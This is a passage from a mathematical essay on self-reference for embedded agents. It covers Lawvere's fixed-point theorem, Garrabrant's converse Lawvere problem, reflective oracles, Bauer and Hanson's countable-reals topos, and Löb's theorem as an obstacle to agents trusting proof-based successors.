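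Each of these applications of Lawvere's theorem also needs mathematics of its own. Higuchi points out that the claim that arithmetic can express substitution needs a separate proof, and that showing G to be irrefutable as well takes a further assumption about the theory. He also warns against treating provably equivalent formulas as the same thing, which Yanofsky's version does. Two equivalent formulas can have different code numbers, so putting their numbers in the same gap can give a true sentence in one case and a false one in the other. Working with the code numbers throughout fixes this and preserves the pattern.

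Yanofsky concludes that "there are really no paradoxes. There are limitations." On his account, a paradox arises when someone assumes that a system has no such limitation. This fits the summit's hope that paradoxes would fall away, but only in a disappointing sense, because the limitation remains after the contradiction is removed, as it did when Zermelo repaired set theory.

Yanofsky also points out that the construction need not use the diagonal, and asks, without answering, whether self-reference really plays a role in these theorems. A policy is missing from the table if it contradicts each agent somewhere. Suppose, for example, that on seeing Ada's description a policy does the opposite of what Ben does when he sees it. On seeing Ben's, it does the opposite of Cai, and on seeing Cai's, the opposite of Ada. This gives refuse, help, refuse, which is missing from the table, although we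 never asked how anyone responds to their own description. In both this construction and the diagonal one, the names of the policies are also the policies' inputs. This is hard for an embedded agent to avoid, because agents are among the things in the world that it has to respond to.

### How little the proof needs

Moving to a category without function objects does not avoid the theorem. Lawvere saw that the argument can start with the two-input table E, without using Y^A, so it works in any category with products. He thought, though, that people would hardly have discovered this version without first thinking of the table as a family of functions.

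The proof of Lawvere's theorem does not need the full structure of a product. Roberts identifies the assumptions it does use in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (*Compositionality*, 2023). A product has projections, which take a pair and return its first or second member. It is also associative, so ((a, b), c) and (a, (b, c)) are interchangeable. The proof uses neither property. It needs a way of putting two objects together, an object to define elements with, and a copying map that is compatible with elements, meaning that picking p and then copying it gives the same result as copying first and then picking p in both places.

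One of his examples is not covered by Lawvere's version. Its objects are countably infinite sets, and its only functions are finite-to-one, meaning that they send at most finitely many inputs to any one output. The projection that keeps the first member of a pair is not allowed, because infinitely many pairs share the same first member. The usual pairs therefore do not form a product in this category, but the copying map x ↦ (x, x) is still allowed. Let A be one of these sets, and let F be any finite-to-one function from pairs of elements of A to whole numbers. The function x ↦ F(x, x) + 1 is also finite-to-one, and it differs from the row for each a at the entry F(a, a), so the table is again missing a row.

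A result from combinatory logic, a theory of functions that can take any function as input, supports the same conclusion. A fixed-point combinator is an expression that produces a fixed point of any function it is given. Roberts recounts that Raymond Smullyan asked whether one could build such an expression from two operations alone. One of them, B, composes functions: ((Bx)y)z = x(yz). The other, W, copies an input so that it can be used twice: (Wx)y = (xy)y. Richard Statman found a way. Composition is part of the definition of every category, so a category theorist who wants to prevent fixed points of this kind has to examine copying closely.

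Roberts also weakened the assumption about names. For a given t, the proof uses the name of only one policy, the f it constructs. An agent designer therefore gains nothing by leaving policies out of a table unless f is one of them.

### The sceptical argument

These results support a stronger argument than the complaint that category theory is only a language. An embedded agent may read descriptions of other agents, so its policy must cover situations that contain such descriptions. The agent can copy what it reads. It also has at least two actions and can take one where it would have taken the other. It follows that no system of descriptions can describe every policy that takes those descriptions as input. The result holds for sets, programs and logical theories, and for any category with products. A new formalism with these features will have the same limitation.

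Five of the eight policies on Ada, Ben and Cai are missing from their table, and most of those are unimportant. The limitation still matters because one missing policy is easy to build when agents can consult a predictor. Suppose P(p, x) predicts what agent p will do on seeing x. An agent that can run P can look up P(x, x) and do the opposite. If this agent's own description is d, then on seeing d it does the opposite of P(d, d), so the prediction is wrong. The agent needs no special intelligence, since it only has to copy its input, consult the predictor once and swap the answer.

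The mapmaker whose builders read the map is in this position. Alexei is not, because nothing in his video game has access to his predictions. Nor is AIXI, because no program among its hypotheses can compute its predictions. Neither reason applies to Emmy, because the predictor is part of her and other agents may be able to read her source code.

This is the strongest form I can give the sceptical claim, and it rests on a theorem of category theory.

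A sceptic therefore cannot also hold that category theory has nothing to contribute on self-reference. Yanofsky presents most of the material with sets and functions, which loses little of the diagonal argument but almost all of the theorem's positive half. Higuchi shows that if all functions between ordinary sets are allowed, every policy can have a name only when there is exactly one possible action. More interesting cases need a category with fewer arrows, and a category theorist can use the general theorem to see which features to change.

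### Doing without copying

A formalism could drop one of the sceptical argument's premises. The most drastic choice is to drop the premise that things can be copied, which is a respectable option in logic. Linear logic does not let a reasoner use an assumption twice unless it is marked "!", which permits unlimited copies. Higuchi notes that being able to place things side by side is not enough for the diagonal proof if a theory has no suitable way of duplicating them.

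It is hard to see how a physical computer could take this way out, because source code is ordinary data and computers copy data all the time. A program can obtain its own source code without access to the file that contains it. *Diagonalization Fixed Point Exercises*, a problem set for people learning the mathematics of agent foundations, asks readers to write a program that prints its own source code, and then one that applies a given function to its source code, for example by printing it backwards. The usual trick is to store a template with a gap and fill the gap with a quotation of the template. This trick depends on copying, because the program uses the same text twice.

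The general result behind such programs is Kleene's recursion theorem. For any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly as its transformed version does. Yanofsky uses the theorem to derive John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines, which output their own descriptions. An embedded agent can therefore have complete access to its own source code without paradox, unless it also has a predictor that always gives the right answer.

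A designer could still make a rule against copying, for instance by using a programming language that allows each description to be used only once. But the rule would also have to apply to the agent's surroundings. If two people each hand Emmy a copy of the same description, she can run one and use the other as its input without copying anything herself. The rule would also stop her from running a description and keeping it for later comparison, and it would prevent the template trick. A theory of agents that cannot copy descriptions might be consistent, but it would describe few of the agents people build.

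Physical computers have limited time and memory, which might seem to offer another way out. The memory limit is the size difficulty again, but a computer's source code is usually much smaller than its memory. Time is the more serious constraint. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) treats a machine's inability to simulate itself within its own time limit as an instance of Lawvere's theorem, and argues that any device with bounded resources faces the same overhead.

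Suppose that every agent has to act within a thousand steps. A predictor that simulates them all needs more than a thousand steps in some cases, so an agent that consults it and does the opposite will miss the deadline. The table therefore excludes this contrary agent, and the predictor can be right about every agent that remains. But the table also excludes the predictor, which is too slow to be one of the agents. A larger machine can predict Emmy this way, but Emmy cannot predict herself this way in time to act on the prediction. She can still copy, but she no longer has a complete predictor of her own size.

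### Doing without an answer every time

A second option is to allow programs that sometimes run forever. There is a universal program U that takes the code of any program p and an input x, and runs p on x. The contrary program runs U on (x, x) and swaps the answer. Like any other program, it has a code, d. When it is given d, it simulates itself running on d, which starts another simulation, and so on without end. The equation U(d, d) = t(U(d, d)) causes no contradiction because neither side ever has a value.

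Every program now has a name, including the contrary one, but the halting problem arises. Higuchi points out that the contradiction returns if we assume a procedure that always decides whether a program will answer. An agent waiting for a prediction therefore cannot, in general, tell whether one will come.

An undefined value may be acceptable to a mathematician, but an agent that never decides still affects the world, because anyone waiting for its help does not get it. One could set a deadline and count silence as refusal, so that each entry in the table is an action again. To contradict its own entry, a program would then have to find out before the deadline what it will have done by then, which brings back the problem of simulating itself quickly enough.

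A milder concession is to give up exact names, since in ordinary English "covering" every policy might mean having a name for something close to it. *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in the online category theory reference nLab, shows that this weaker condition does not guarantee fixed points. Its example uses functions from the whole numbers to the points of a circle. A countable collection of them can come as close as one likes to any such function on any finite set of inputs, yet rotating the circle by a quarter turn moves every point.

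The same construction works with helping and refusing. If the agents are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, the table can contain every policy that helps on only finitely many descriptions, because there are countably many such policies. Then for any policy and any finite list of descriptions, some agent in the table agrees with that policy on the entire list. The table still omits the opposite of the diagonal, but no finite test can show that. This may be enough for an agent that will only ever meet finitely many others, though it is less reassuring if the test left out the description of one of them.

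### Changing the outputs

The remaining premise is that some map from Y to itself has no fixed point. It still holds if agents are given another action. Yanofsky makes the point with a stronger version of the liar paradox, aimed at people who call "this sentence is false" meaningless. A sentence that describes itself as false or meaningless leads to a contradiction whether it is labelled true, false or meaningless. Likewise, if agents may help, refuse or abstain, a contrary policy can refuse where the diagonal entry is "help" and help everywhere else. This rule changes every action, so it has no fixed point, and a similar rule exists for any set with at least two members.

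A formalism that takes this approach must therefore restrict the maps as well as choose the outputs. If the outputs are probabilities of helping, swapping the actions sends p to 1 − p, which has a fixed point at one half. But if the agent is certain to help when p is at most one half and certain to refuse otherwise, the map has no fixed point, so the formalism must exclude such jumps. Excluding jumps is not always enough, because if the outputs are compass directions, turning by ninety degrees involves no jumps but changes every direction.

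A fixed point for every permitted map on the set of outputs removes the obstacle to complete self-description, but doesn't guarantee the names that a formalism needs to let agents describe themselves completely. Lawvere's theorem derives fixed points from names, not names from fixed points. In *Self-reference and fixed points*, Soto-Andrade and Varela (1984) conjectured that any structure with the fixed-point property inherits it from a larger structure that can represent its own maps, and proved this for certain ordered sets with continuous maps. For researchers on agent foundations, the open question is whether a suitable space of descriptions exists when the outputs are probabilities. *Fixed Points*, the collection that contains the exercises, lists this question among its research topics as the "converse Lawvere problem".

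## Settings in which every policy has a code

The converse Lawvere problem is to find a setting where the outputs are probabilities and every policy has a code. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) asked whether there is a topological space X with a continuous surjection from X onto [0,1]^X, the space of continuous functions from X to the numbers between 0 and 1. A topological space is a set with a notion of nearness, a continuous function has no jumps, and a surjection reaches every member of its target.

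### Agents that output probabilities

Garrabrant considered an agent that can randomise between two actions. Its policy gives the probability of the first action for each possible observation. Suppose the agent observes only one other agent. Then each possible observation is an agent, so a policy is a function from the space X of agents to [0,1]. Garrabrant required this function to be continuous. He also wanted a small change in an agent to make only a small change in its policy, so the map from agents to policies must be continuous too. If that map is a surjection, every continuous policy belongs to some agent.

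The diagonal argument rules out a code for every policy when policies output one of two definite actions, but not when they output probabilities, because every continuous map from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The graph of such a map starts on or above the line y = x and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line. Garrabrant suggested checking proposed solutions against the circle, which has continuous maps to itself with no fixed point. Any construction that would work equally well with a circle in place of [0,1] must contain a mistake.

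Garrabrant also wanted to connect two families of theorems. Lawvere's theorem covers Gödel's results and programs that print their own source code. Brouwer's theorem and its relatives imply that games have Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If X existed, the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem would follow directly from Lawvere's. Garrabrant credited Qiaochu Yuan with noticing the link and with having asked the same question three years earlier.

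Even requiring policies to be continuous limits how well an agent can play in some games. A commenter on the post gave the example of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and the first player wins if the choices match. The first player should always play tails against an opponent who plays heads 49% of the time, but always play heads against one who plays heads 51% of the time. The best reply jumps at 50%, so an agent with a continuous policy cannot play perfectly against all such opponents.

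### Fair agents and a stronger question

A surjection gives a code to every policy that one can write down in advance, but some useful policies refer to the code of the agent that follows them. For example, suppose two agents can read each other's code and must each decide whether to cooperate. FairBot cooperates with any agent A with the same probability that A cooperates with FairBot. We need to know FairBot's code already to define this policy.

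In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (October 2017), Garrabrant asked for a space where such agents exist. He calls a continuous function f from X to Y ubiquitous if, for every continuous function g from X to Y, f(x) = g(x) for some x. The stronger problem is to find a space X with a ubiquitous function from X to [0,1]^X. Any such function is also a surjection, since for any policy, g can be the constant function that sends every agent to that policy.

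To get a FairBot, let g send each agent B to the policy "treat everyone as they would treat B". Surjectivity of f only guarantees that some agent follows g(B), and that agent might not be B. If f is ubiquitous, then some agent B follows g(B) itself, and this B is a FairBot.

The same reasoning gives an UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability 1 − p when the other agent cooperates with it with probability p. If FairBot and UnfairBot had to make definite choices, no pair of choices would work, because FairBot would have to match UnfairBot while UnfairBot did the opposite of FairBot. If they can randomize, p = 1 − p, so each cooperates with probability 1/2. Two FairBots only have to satisfy p = p, which holds for every p, so the definition doesn't settle whether they cooperate.

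### Attempts to answer the question in topology

Garrabrant had first asked for a homeomorphism, which is a continuous surjection that also has a continuous inverse. Sam Eisenstat showed that this is impossible. With a homeomorphism, the construction in Lawvere's proof would pick out a fixed point of each continuous map from [0,1] to itself, and that fixed point would vary continuously with the map. This fails for the maps that add a small number s to their input and cut the result off at 0 and 1. The only fixed point is 1 when s is positive and 0 when s is negative, so the chosen fixed point has to jump as s passes through zero. A surjection without a continuous inverse avoids this argument because a map's code need not vary continuously with the map.

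Several people then ruled out large classes of spaces. Stuart Armstrong first proposed a space made of countably many open intervals. He later proved that it fails, as do all manifolds (such as lines, spheres and their higher-dimensional relatives) and all countable unions of manifolds. Each of these spaces is a union of countably many compact pieces, and a continuous function sends each piece to a compact set of policies. These sets are too thin for countably many of them to cover the space of policies.

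In the discussion under *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, David Simmons considered uniform continuity, where the precision needed in the input depends only on the precision wanted in the output. He proved that under this requirement, no space with a notion of distance can give every policy a code. His proof constructs a policy that needs more precise information about the observed agent than the supposedly complete table uses anywhere. He interpreted this as a resource limit, since an agent that can distinguish inputs only up to some precision cannot follow every policy.

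He also gave an example that shows how quickly the required resources grow. Suppose that codes are infinite strings of bits, and consider only policies that read the first n bits of a code and then definitely help or refuse. Those n bits can take 2ⁿ values, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such policies, and it takes 2ⁿ bits to tell them all apart. For n = 30, an agent would need more than a billion bits of its own code to specify how it responds to 30 bits of another agent's code. This problem is similar to the difficulty of size, although it arose from a question about self-reference.

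Infinite strings of bits cannot answer Garrabrant's question if strings count as near when they agree on a long initial stretch. Let d(x) be the probability that agent x helps on seeing its own code. If the table is continuous, some fixed number of bits of x is always enough to work out d(x) to within 0.1. A policy can therefore read that many bits, refuse if the estimate is above one half, and help otherwise. This policy is continuous because it depends on finitely many bits, but its probability of helping differs from d(x) by at least 0.4 for every x, so no agent follows it. Brouwer's theorem doesn't help here because the jump from helping to refusing happens between strings that are not near each other. Having [0,1] as the set of outputs is therefore not enough, and the codes, or the functions that read them, must also prevent such a jump.

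McCallum (2020), in the preprint *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, claims to settle the original question. The preprint gives a proof from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, that no space X works if [0,1]^X can be given the topology required of a function object. The proof does not cover spaces where no such topology exists. For those, one could still ask Garrabrant's alternative question, which requires only a continuous table from pairs of agents to [0,1] in which every continuous policy appears as a row.

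McCallum also claims a positive result that uses two notions of nearness on the same set of codes. Each code is a string of bits whose length is the first uncountable ordinal, far longer than an ordinary infinite string. For codes of the agent whose policy is in question, nearness means agreeing on a countable initial stretch, while for codes of the agent being observed, it means agreeing on some finite collection of bits. McCallum claims that this gives a surjection onto the continuous policies for which Lawvere's proof still works.

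Higuchi points out that the surjection alone does not guarantee this. The diagonal d(x) must also be continuous in the second sense, which depends on finitely many bits at a time. The bit-string argument seems to rule that out, because a policy could again read enough bits to estimate d(x) and move well away from it. If so, the surjection does not yield Brouwer's theorem, even if it exists.

The history of the claims is another reason I would not treat the general topological question as settled. McCallum first announced that a single topology would be enough, then withdrew the claim after Alex Mennen found a problem. Mennen also corrected a remark about computational complexity in McCallum's summary, *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*. McCallum had submitted the work to a journal, but it does not seem to have been published. Higuchi's survey records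 the proposed connection without reproducing the proofs.

### Reflective oracles

Eisenstat replaced continuity with computability. He used reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) had introduced in *Reflective Oracles* for a problem in game theory. Game theorists usually list the players at the start, as a special kind of object, but Fallenstein and her colleagues wanted players to be ordinary parts of the environment, like rocks or clouds. If the players are ordinary programs that try to predict each other by simulation, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. An oracle for the halting problem doesn't help, because it only answers questions about programs without an oracle, and the players now have one.

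A reflective oracle O answers questions about programs that can flip coins and can consult O themselves. A question consists of a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1. M must halt with probability one and return 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every question:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

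If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer, or choose at random with any odds. Repeated calls are independent, so the same borderline question can get different answers.

Let M be the program that queries the oracle about itself with p = ½ and returns the opposite of the answer, so M = 1 − O(M, ½). If M returned 1 with probability greater than ½, the oracle would answer 1 and M would always return 0, which is a contradiction. If the probability were less than ½, the oracle would answer 0 and M would always return 1, which is also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly ½, which requires the oracle to answer 1 half the time. By the same reasoning, if M queried the oracle with p = 0.7 instead, it would return 1 with probability exactly 0.7.

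It is harder to prove that a single oracle can handle every question at once. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's. Any assignment of probabilities to the oracle's answers determines how all the programs would behave, and that behaviour determines which answers the two conditions permit. Usually they permit only one answer to a question, but in a borderline case they permit any probability from 0 to 1. Each assignment is therefore mapped to a set of permitted assignments. Kakutani's theorem applies to maps like this, which send a point to a suitable set of points, and it guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own permitted set and is therefore a reflective oracle.

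Fallenstein and her colleagues used the oracle to build agents. Suppose an agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1, and values these at 1 and 0.75. A program E returns 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, where u(a) is the value of action a. In this case the probability is (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability above one half. The oracle returns 0, so the agent takes action 0. If the environment contains other agents, the values may depend on what they do, and their choices may depend on this agent's. This doesn't cause an infinite loop, because each agent calls the oracle only once. Fallenstein and her colleagues proved that such agents play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time.

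This deals with self-reference, but it assumes the boundary difficulty is already solved. The agent is given a program that computes what would happen if it took each action, so someone has already separated its choice from the rest of the world. The agents must also share an oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one they play, so part of their coordination comes from outside their own reasoning.

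### Eisenstat's answer

*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Sam Eisenstat, 2017) proved that, with a reflective oracle, every policy that a program can implement has a code in a complete table, and a program can implement the table too. The codes are whole numbers, and a policy gives a probability of returning 1 for each number. Eisenstat said this answered Garrabrant's question "in spirit", because the original question about topological spaces remained open.

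The main obstacle is that a list of all programs includes some that never return an output. Eisenstat's definition of a reflective oracle therefore allows questions about these too. For example, suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer "yes" for thresholds below 0.3 and "no" for thresholds above 0.8. Between those thresholds it has some freedom in how it answers, which amounts to filling in outputs for the runs that never end.

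His key lemma replaces each program with one that always returns an answer. The replacement queries the oracle on whether the original program's probability of returning 1 is above or below one half, then flips a coin. On heads it stops and returns 1 for "above" or 0 for "below". On tails it repeats the procedure on the half of the interval from 0 to 1 that the oracle's answer indicates. Suppose the original returns 1 with probability 0.7. This is above one half, so the replacement returns 1 with probability ½ at the first step. The next threshold is 0.75, and 0.7 is below it, so the replacement returns 0 with probability ¼. The third threshold is 0.625, and 0.7 is above it, which adds ⅛ to the probability of returning 1. The total probability of returning 1 is ½ + ⅛ + 1⁄16 + … = 0.7. The procedure stops with probability one because it has an even chance of stopping at each step.

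A program that always answers keeps the same probabilities, so every policy remains in the table, including the contrary policy, whose entry for its own code is one half. Eisenstat also proved the ubiquitous version, which gives a true FairBot, by combining the lemma with Kleene's recursion theorem. Garrabrant had already remarked that reflective oracles might have all the benefits he hoped to get from a topological solution.

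Eisenstat then derived Brouwer's theorem from his result by following Lawvere's proof. He pointed out that this derivation is circular, because the oracle's existence depends on Kakutani's theorem. He also noted that the analogy with the original problem would be stronger in a Cartesian closed category whose arrows are the functions computable with the oracle. He expected such a category to come from something like an effective topos, a mathematical universe built from computable functions, and left this to future work.

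The result has two serious drawbacks. No ordinary program can compute a full reflective oracle, and agents lose definite, repeatable answers in borderline cases. The first drawback is less severe for limited sets of questions. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that if a finite set of programs query the oracle only about one another, and each makes a bounded number of calls, one can find suitable answers by computing a Nash equilibrium of a certain game. For n questions with at most B calls each, the game has n(2B + 1) players. The game for the program that contradicts the oracle about itself has three players.

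### Two older escapes

Computer scientists had found settings with complete tables long before this. The oldest is the class of partial computable functions, where the contrary program has a code but never halts when run on that code. Eisenstat quotes Gödel, who called it "a kind of miracle" that diagonalising does not lead outside this class. Reflective oracles achieve the same kind of completeness as Turing's universal machine, but an agent with a reflective oracle always gets an answer.

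The other escape uses domains, which Dana Scott developed as a mathematical account of programs. A domain is a set ordered by how much information its members contain, and its least member, ⊥, stands for no information. The permitted functions preserve this order, so learning more about the input never makes a program retract part of its output. They also preserve limits, which roughly means that any finite piece of output depends on a finite piece of input. Domains and these functions form a Cartesian closed category when suitably defined, and some domains X are isomorphic to X^X, so every member of such an X is both a code and a function on codes.

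If the outputs are ⊥, "help" and "refuse", swapping the two actions leaves ⊥ unchanged, so ⊥ is a fixed point. The order also rules out the strengthened liar, a rule that turns "help" into "refuse" and everything else, including ⊥, into "help". A program following that rule would output "help" while it had no information, then have to change its output to "refuse" when "help" came in, which the order does not allow. An agent can still abstain as a deliberate third action, but it cannot follow a rule that reacts to the absence of an answer.

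Participants in the discussion of Garrabrant's question hoped that domains might solve it directly. They observed that it would be enough to find a space X with a continuous surjection f onto X^X and with [0,1] as a retract. The retract condition means that there are continuous maps s from [0,1] to X and r from X to [0,1] such that r ∘ s is the identity on [0,1]. Given a policy q from X to [0,1], the composite s ∘ q maps X to itself, so it has a code x with f(x) = s ∘ q. Then r ∘ f(x) = r ∘ s ∘ q = q, so x also serves as a code for q.

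This cannot work with the ordinary interval because Scott's isomorphism provides a continuous way of choosing fixed points, which a retract would inherit. The maps that add a small number s and cut off at 0 and 1 show that [0,1] has no such choice. Approximate numbers, where an output such as [0.2, 0.6] means "somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6", avoid this problem but change the answer to the contrary question. When applied to the whole interval from 0 to 1, which represents no information, the rule that sends p to 1 − p returns the whole interval again. The domain's answer is therefore "somewhere between 0 and 1", whereas a reflective oracle gives one half.

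### A topos with countably many reals

Category theorists have since found a setting much closer to the one Eisenstat wanted. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) constructs a topos in which the whole numbers map onto the real numbers. A topos is a Cartesian closed category with enough structure to do most ordinary mathematics inside it, though sometimes with weaker logic. Bauer and Hanson's slides on the work in progress, for a Topos Institute colloquium in May 2022, include a section called "Beating diagonalization".

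Cantor's first proof that the reals are uncountable takes a proposed list of reals and constructs a number missing from it. At each step, the construction shrinks an interval to exclude one listed number. It keeps the lower part of the interval if that number is high and the upper part if it is low. A number in the middle may count as either. A program that does this must choose using whatever approximation it receives, and two approximations to the same number may lead to different choices. The result can therefore depend on how the list is represented as well as on the numbers in it.

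Joseph Miller saw that one can defeat the diagonal argument by allowing only computations whose result does not depend on how the input is represented. He constructed a sequence μ of numbers between 0 and 1 such that if program n computes a number in [0,1] from μ in this uniform way, that number is μ(n). The sequence therefore contains every number in [0,1] that one can compute from it uniformly. Bauer and Hanson built their topos out of computations of this kind.

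In Bauer and Hanson's topos, the whole numbers also map onto the Hilbert cube, whose members are infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. Each sequence is a function from the whole numbers to [0,1], which is the form of Garrabrant's policies if agents are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every policy of this form therefore has a code inside the topos. Bauer and Hanson were studying the real numbers, so the application to agents is an inference from the form of their theorem. The result is still a positive answer to Garrabrant's question, with a topos in place of topological spaces. Bauer and Hanson also obtain Brouwer's theorem as a simple consequence of Lawvere's, as Garrabrant had hoped to, though the construction of μ uses a generalisation of Kakutani's theorem.

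The topos has weaker logic than ordinary mathematics. The law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false, fails there, and so does the axiom of countable choice. Any two real numbers x and y in the topos satisfy x ≤ y or x ≥ y, but they do not in general satisfy x = y or x ≠ y. Similarly, the reflective oracle can always report that a probability is at most p or at least p, but its answer does not show whether the probability equals p.

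Cantor's diagonal argument for sequences of zeros and ones is valid in every topos, so it still works here. Any population of agents with definite yes-or-no policies therefore lacks at least one such policy.

### What the change of setting achieved

The table compares what happens when an agent looks up its own entry and does the opposite.

| Setting | The agent's entry for its own code | Main cost |
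|---|---|---|
| Partial computable functions | None, because the program runs forever | In general, no program can tell whether an answer will come |
| Scott's domains | No information | An undefined value counts as an output |
| Reflective oracles | One half | Borderline answers may be random, and no program can compute the full oracle |
| Bauer and Hanson's topos | One half | Excluded middle and countable choice fail |

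These settings are the best evidence against the view that changing the setting makes no difference. In each one, the contrary agent has a code without contradiction. A sceptic can reply that none of them lets an agent do all three things the diagonal argument required: predict every definite choice, always get an answer, and always be able to do the opposite. I think the sceptic is right, but has then conceded that an agent can give up one of these abilities and keep a great deal of self-knowledge.

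In each of these settings, every policy has a code because of the choice of functions, not the notation. Ordinary sets and suitable domains both form Cartesian closed categories, and the same definition of a function object applies to both. Domains allow complete codes because their category has fewer functions. Eisenstat proved his theorem without defining a category.

Category theory still helped in finding these settings. Lawvere's theorem shows why probabilities are a more promising set of outputs than yes and no, and that observation led to Garrabrant's question. The phrase "every function" also has a definite meaning only once we specify which functions exist, and specifying a category is one way to do that. Bauer and Hanson's result relies more directly on category theory, because the claim that the reals are countable is false in ordinary mathematics and can be true only in a different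 mathematical universe.

A commenter on *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* asked why Eisenstat wrote of a "converse Lawvere" problem when computability theorists already call having a universal machine the "utm property". The commenter thought that having maps to [0,1] was too little reason for a new name. Eisenstat agreed that his result was a universal-machine property and that the name was a bit odd. A small group of researchers had used it for the topological question before he moved to computability. But he was interested in comparing categories, which the older name leaves out, because diagonal arguments and topological fixed-point theorems both appear in work on reflective oracles and on related theories of truth and belief.

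More recent work on embedded prediction, by Meulemans and colleagues and by Wyeth and Hutter, uses the theory of computation rather than categories. Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents use reflective oracles, also draw on research from the 1990s by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer on players who learn to predict each other. Benya Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles*, which concerns oracles that predict whole streams of bits, already contained an important ingredient for such agents. An agent like AIXI needs a prior that covers every program, but some programs stop producing output. Fallenstein's solution was to pick a program at random, run it and let the oracle fill in the probabilities of any missing bits. The resulting prior is consistent and gives every program's predictions at least a fixed share of the weight, so an agent's hypotheses can include worlds that contain other agents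 with the same oracle.

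## Löb's theorem and agents that trust their own reasoning

Reflective oracles help agents predict one another. What Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation also requires Emmy to trust a successor's conclusions without checking them all, and mathematical logic sets a precise limit on that trust.

### An agent that acts on proofs

Suppose Emmy takes an action only if she can prove in some theory T that the action is safe. T might be Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) plus a description of her world. She designs a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory, but finds proofs a thousand times faster. It would be strange if she had to reject the successor, since it uses her standard of safety.

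Before she switches the successor on, Emmy has to prove that doing so is safe. She cannot list everything it will do, because working that out would mean doing its job herself. But she can prove that it will take an action only if T proves the action safe. She then has to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe". If □φ stands for "T proves φ", she needs □φ → φ for every φ of the form "this action is safe", including those about actions she has never considered.

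People who believe the axioms of T make this step without hesitation, but Emmy has to make it inside T. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The obstacle comes from a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955.

**Löb's theorem.** If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can therefore prove □φ → φ (if T proves φ, then φ is true) only if it also proves φ. Suppose T proved □φ → φ for every claim that an action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including setting fire to the house. Emmy can't avoid the problem by trusting T only about safety, because some of the safety claims T proved would be false.

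She can still approve a single action if the successor shows her its proof, since she can follow the proof and reach the conclusion herself. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so this is a reasonable option for decisions that can wait. It doesn't work if the successor has to act quickly or has already replaced her.

### Deriving the theorem

The derivation uses three rules about provability, which hold for Peano arithmetic and similar theories:

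- **Rule 1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **Rule 2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **Rule 3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

The proof also uses a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. L can be read as "if T proves this sentence, then φ". The construction that produces Gödel's sentence also produces L. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. From the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
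2. By rule 1, T proves that this implication is provable. Applying rule 2 twice gives □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. Rule 3 gives □L → □□L, so T proves □L → □φ.
4. By assumption T proves □φ → φ, so it proves □L → φ.
5. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By rule 1, T proves □L. Together with step 4, this means that T proves φ.

*Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) explains the argument by comparing it with a paradoxical proof that Santa Claus exists. Consider the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we suppose that it is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence claims. So it is true, and Santa Claus exists. With "provable" in place of "true", the argument fails at step 4 unless we assume that if Santa Claus's existence is provable, then he exists. Löb's theorem says that if T can prove this assumption, then T can prove that Santa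 Claus exists.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ means that T does not prove 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. T can prove this only if it proves 0 = 1.

Emmy might try reasoning in a stronger theory than her successor's. Let T₁ be T₀ together with an axiom for each φ saying that if T₀ proves φ, then φ. An agent using T₁ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₀. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because T₁'s added axioms cover only proofs in T₀. But the successor can approve only agents with a theory weaker than T₀. If Emmy starts with a hundred such extensions, she can have a hundred generations of successors, but each must use a weaker theory than the one before, even though the agents are supposed to improve.

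The more recent *Understanding Trust* sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. A property tiles if it persists from an agent to its successors. An agent that maximises expected utility needs to expect its successor to do well, which is a weaker requirement than proving that all of the successor's actions are safe.

### Two programs that trust each other

Löb's theorem can also help an agent. Gross and his co-authors discuss a version of FairBot that cooperates with an opponent if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose FairBot plays against a copy of itself, and let φ be the claim that they cooperate. If T proves φ, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate. T proves this implication, □φ → φ, from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, T then proves φ, so the two programs cooperate.

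Garrabrant's probabilistic version of FairBot left this question open. The proof-based agents can rely on □φ → φ because their own code makes it true for this one φ. Emmy cannot do the same, because nothing in her code ensures that an action is safe if T proves it is.

### Trust as an interpreter

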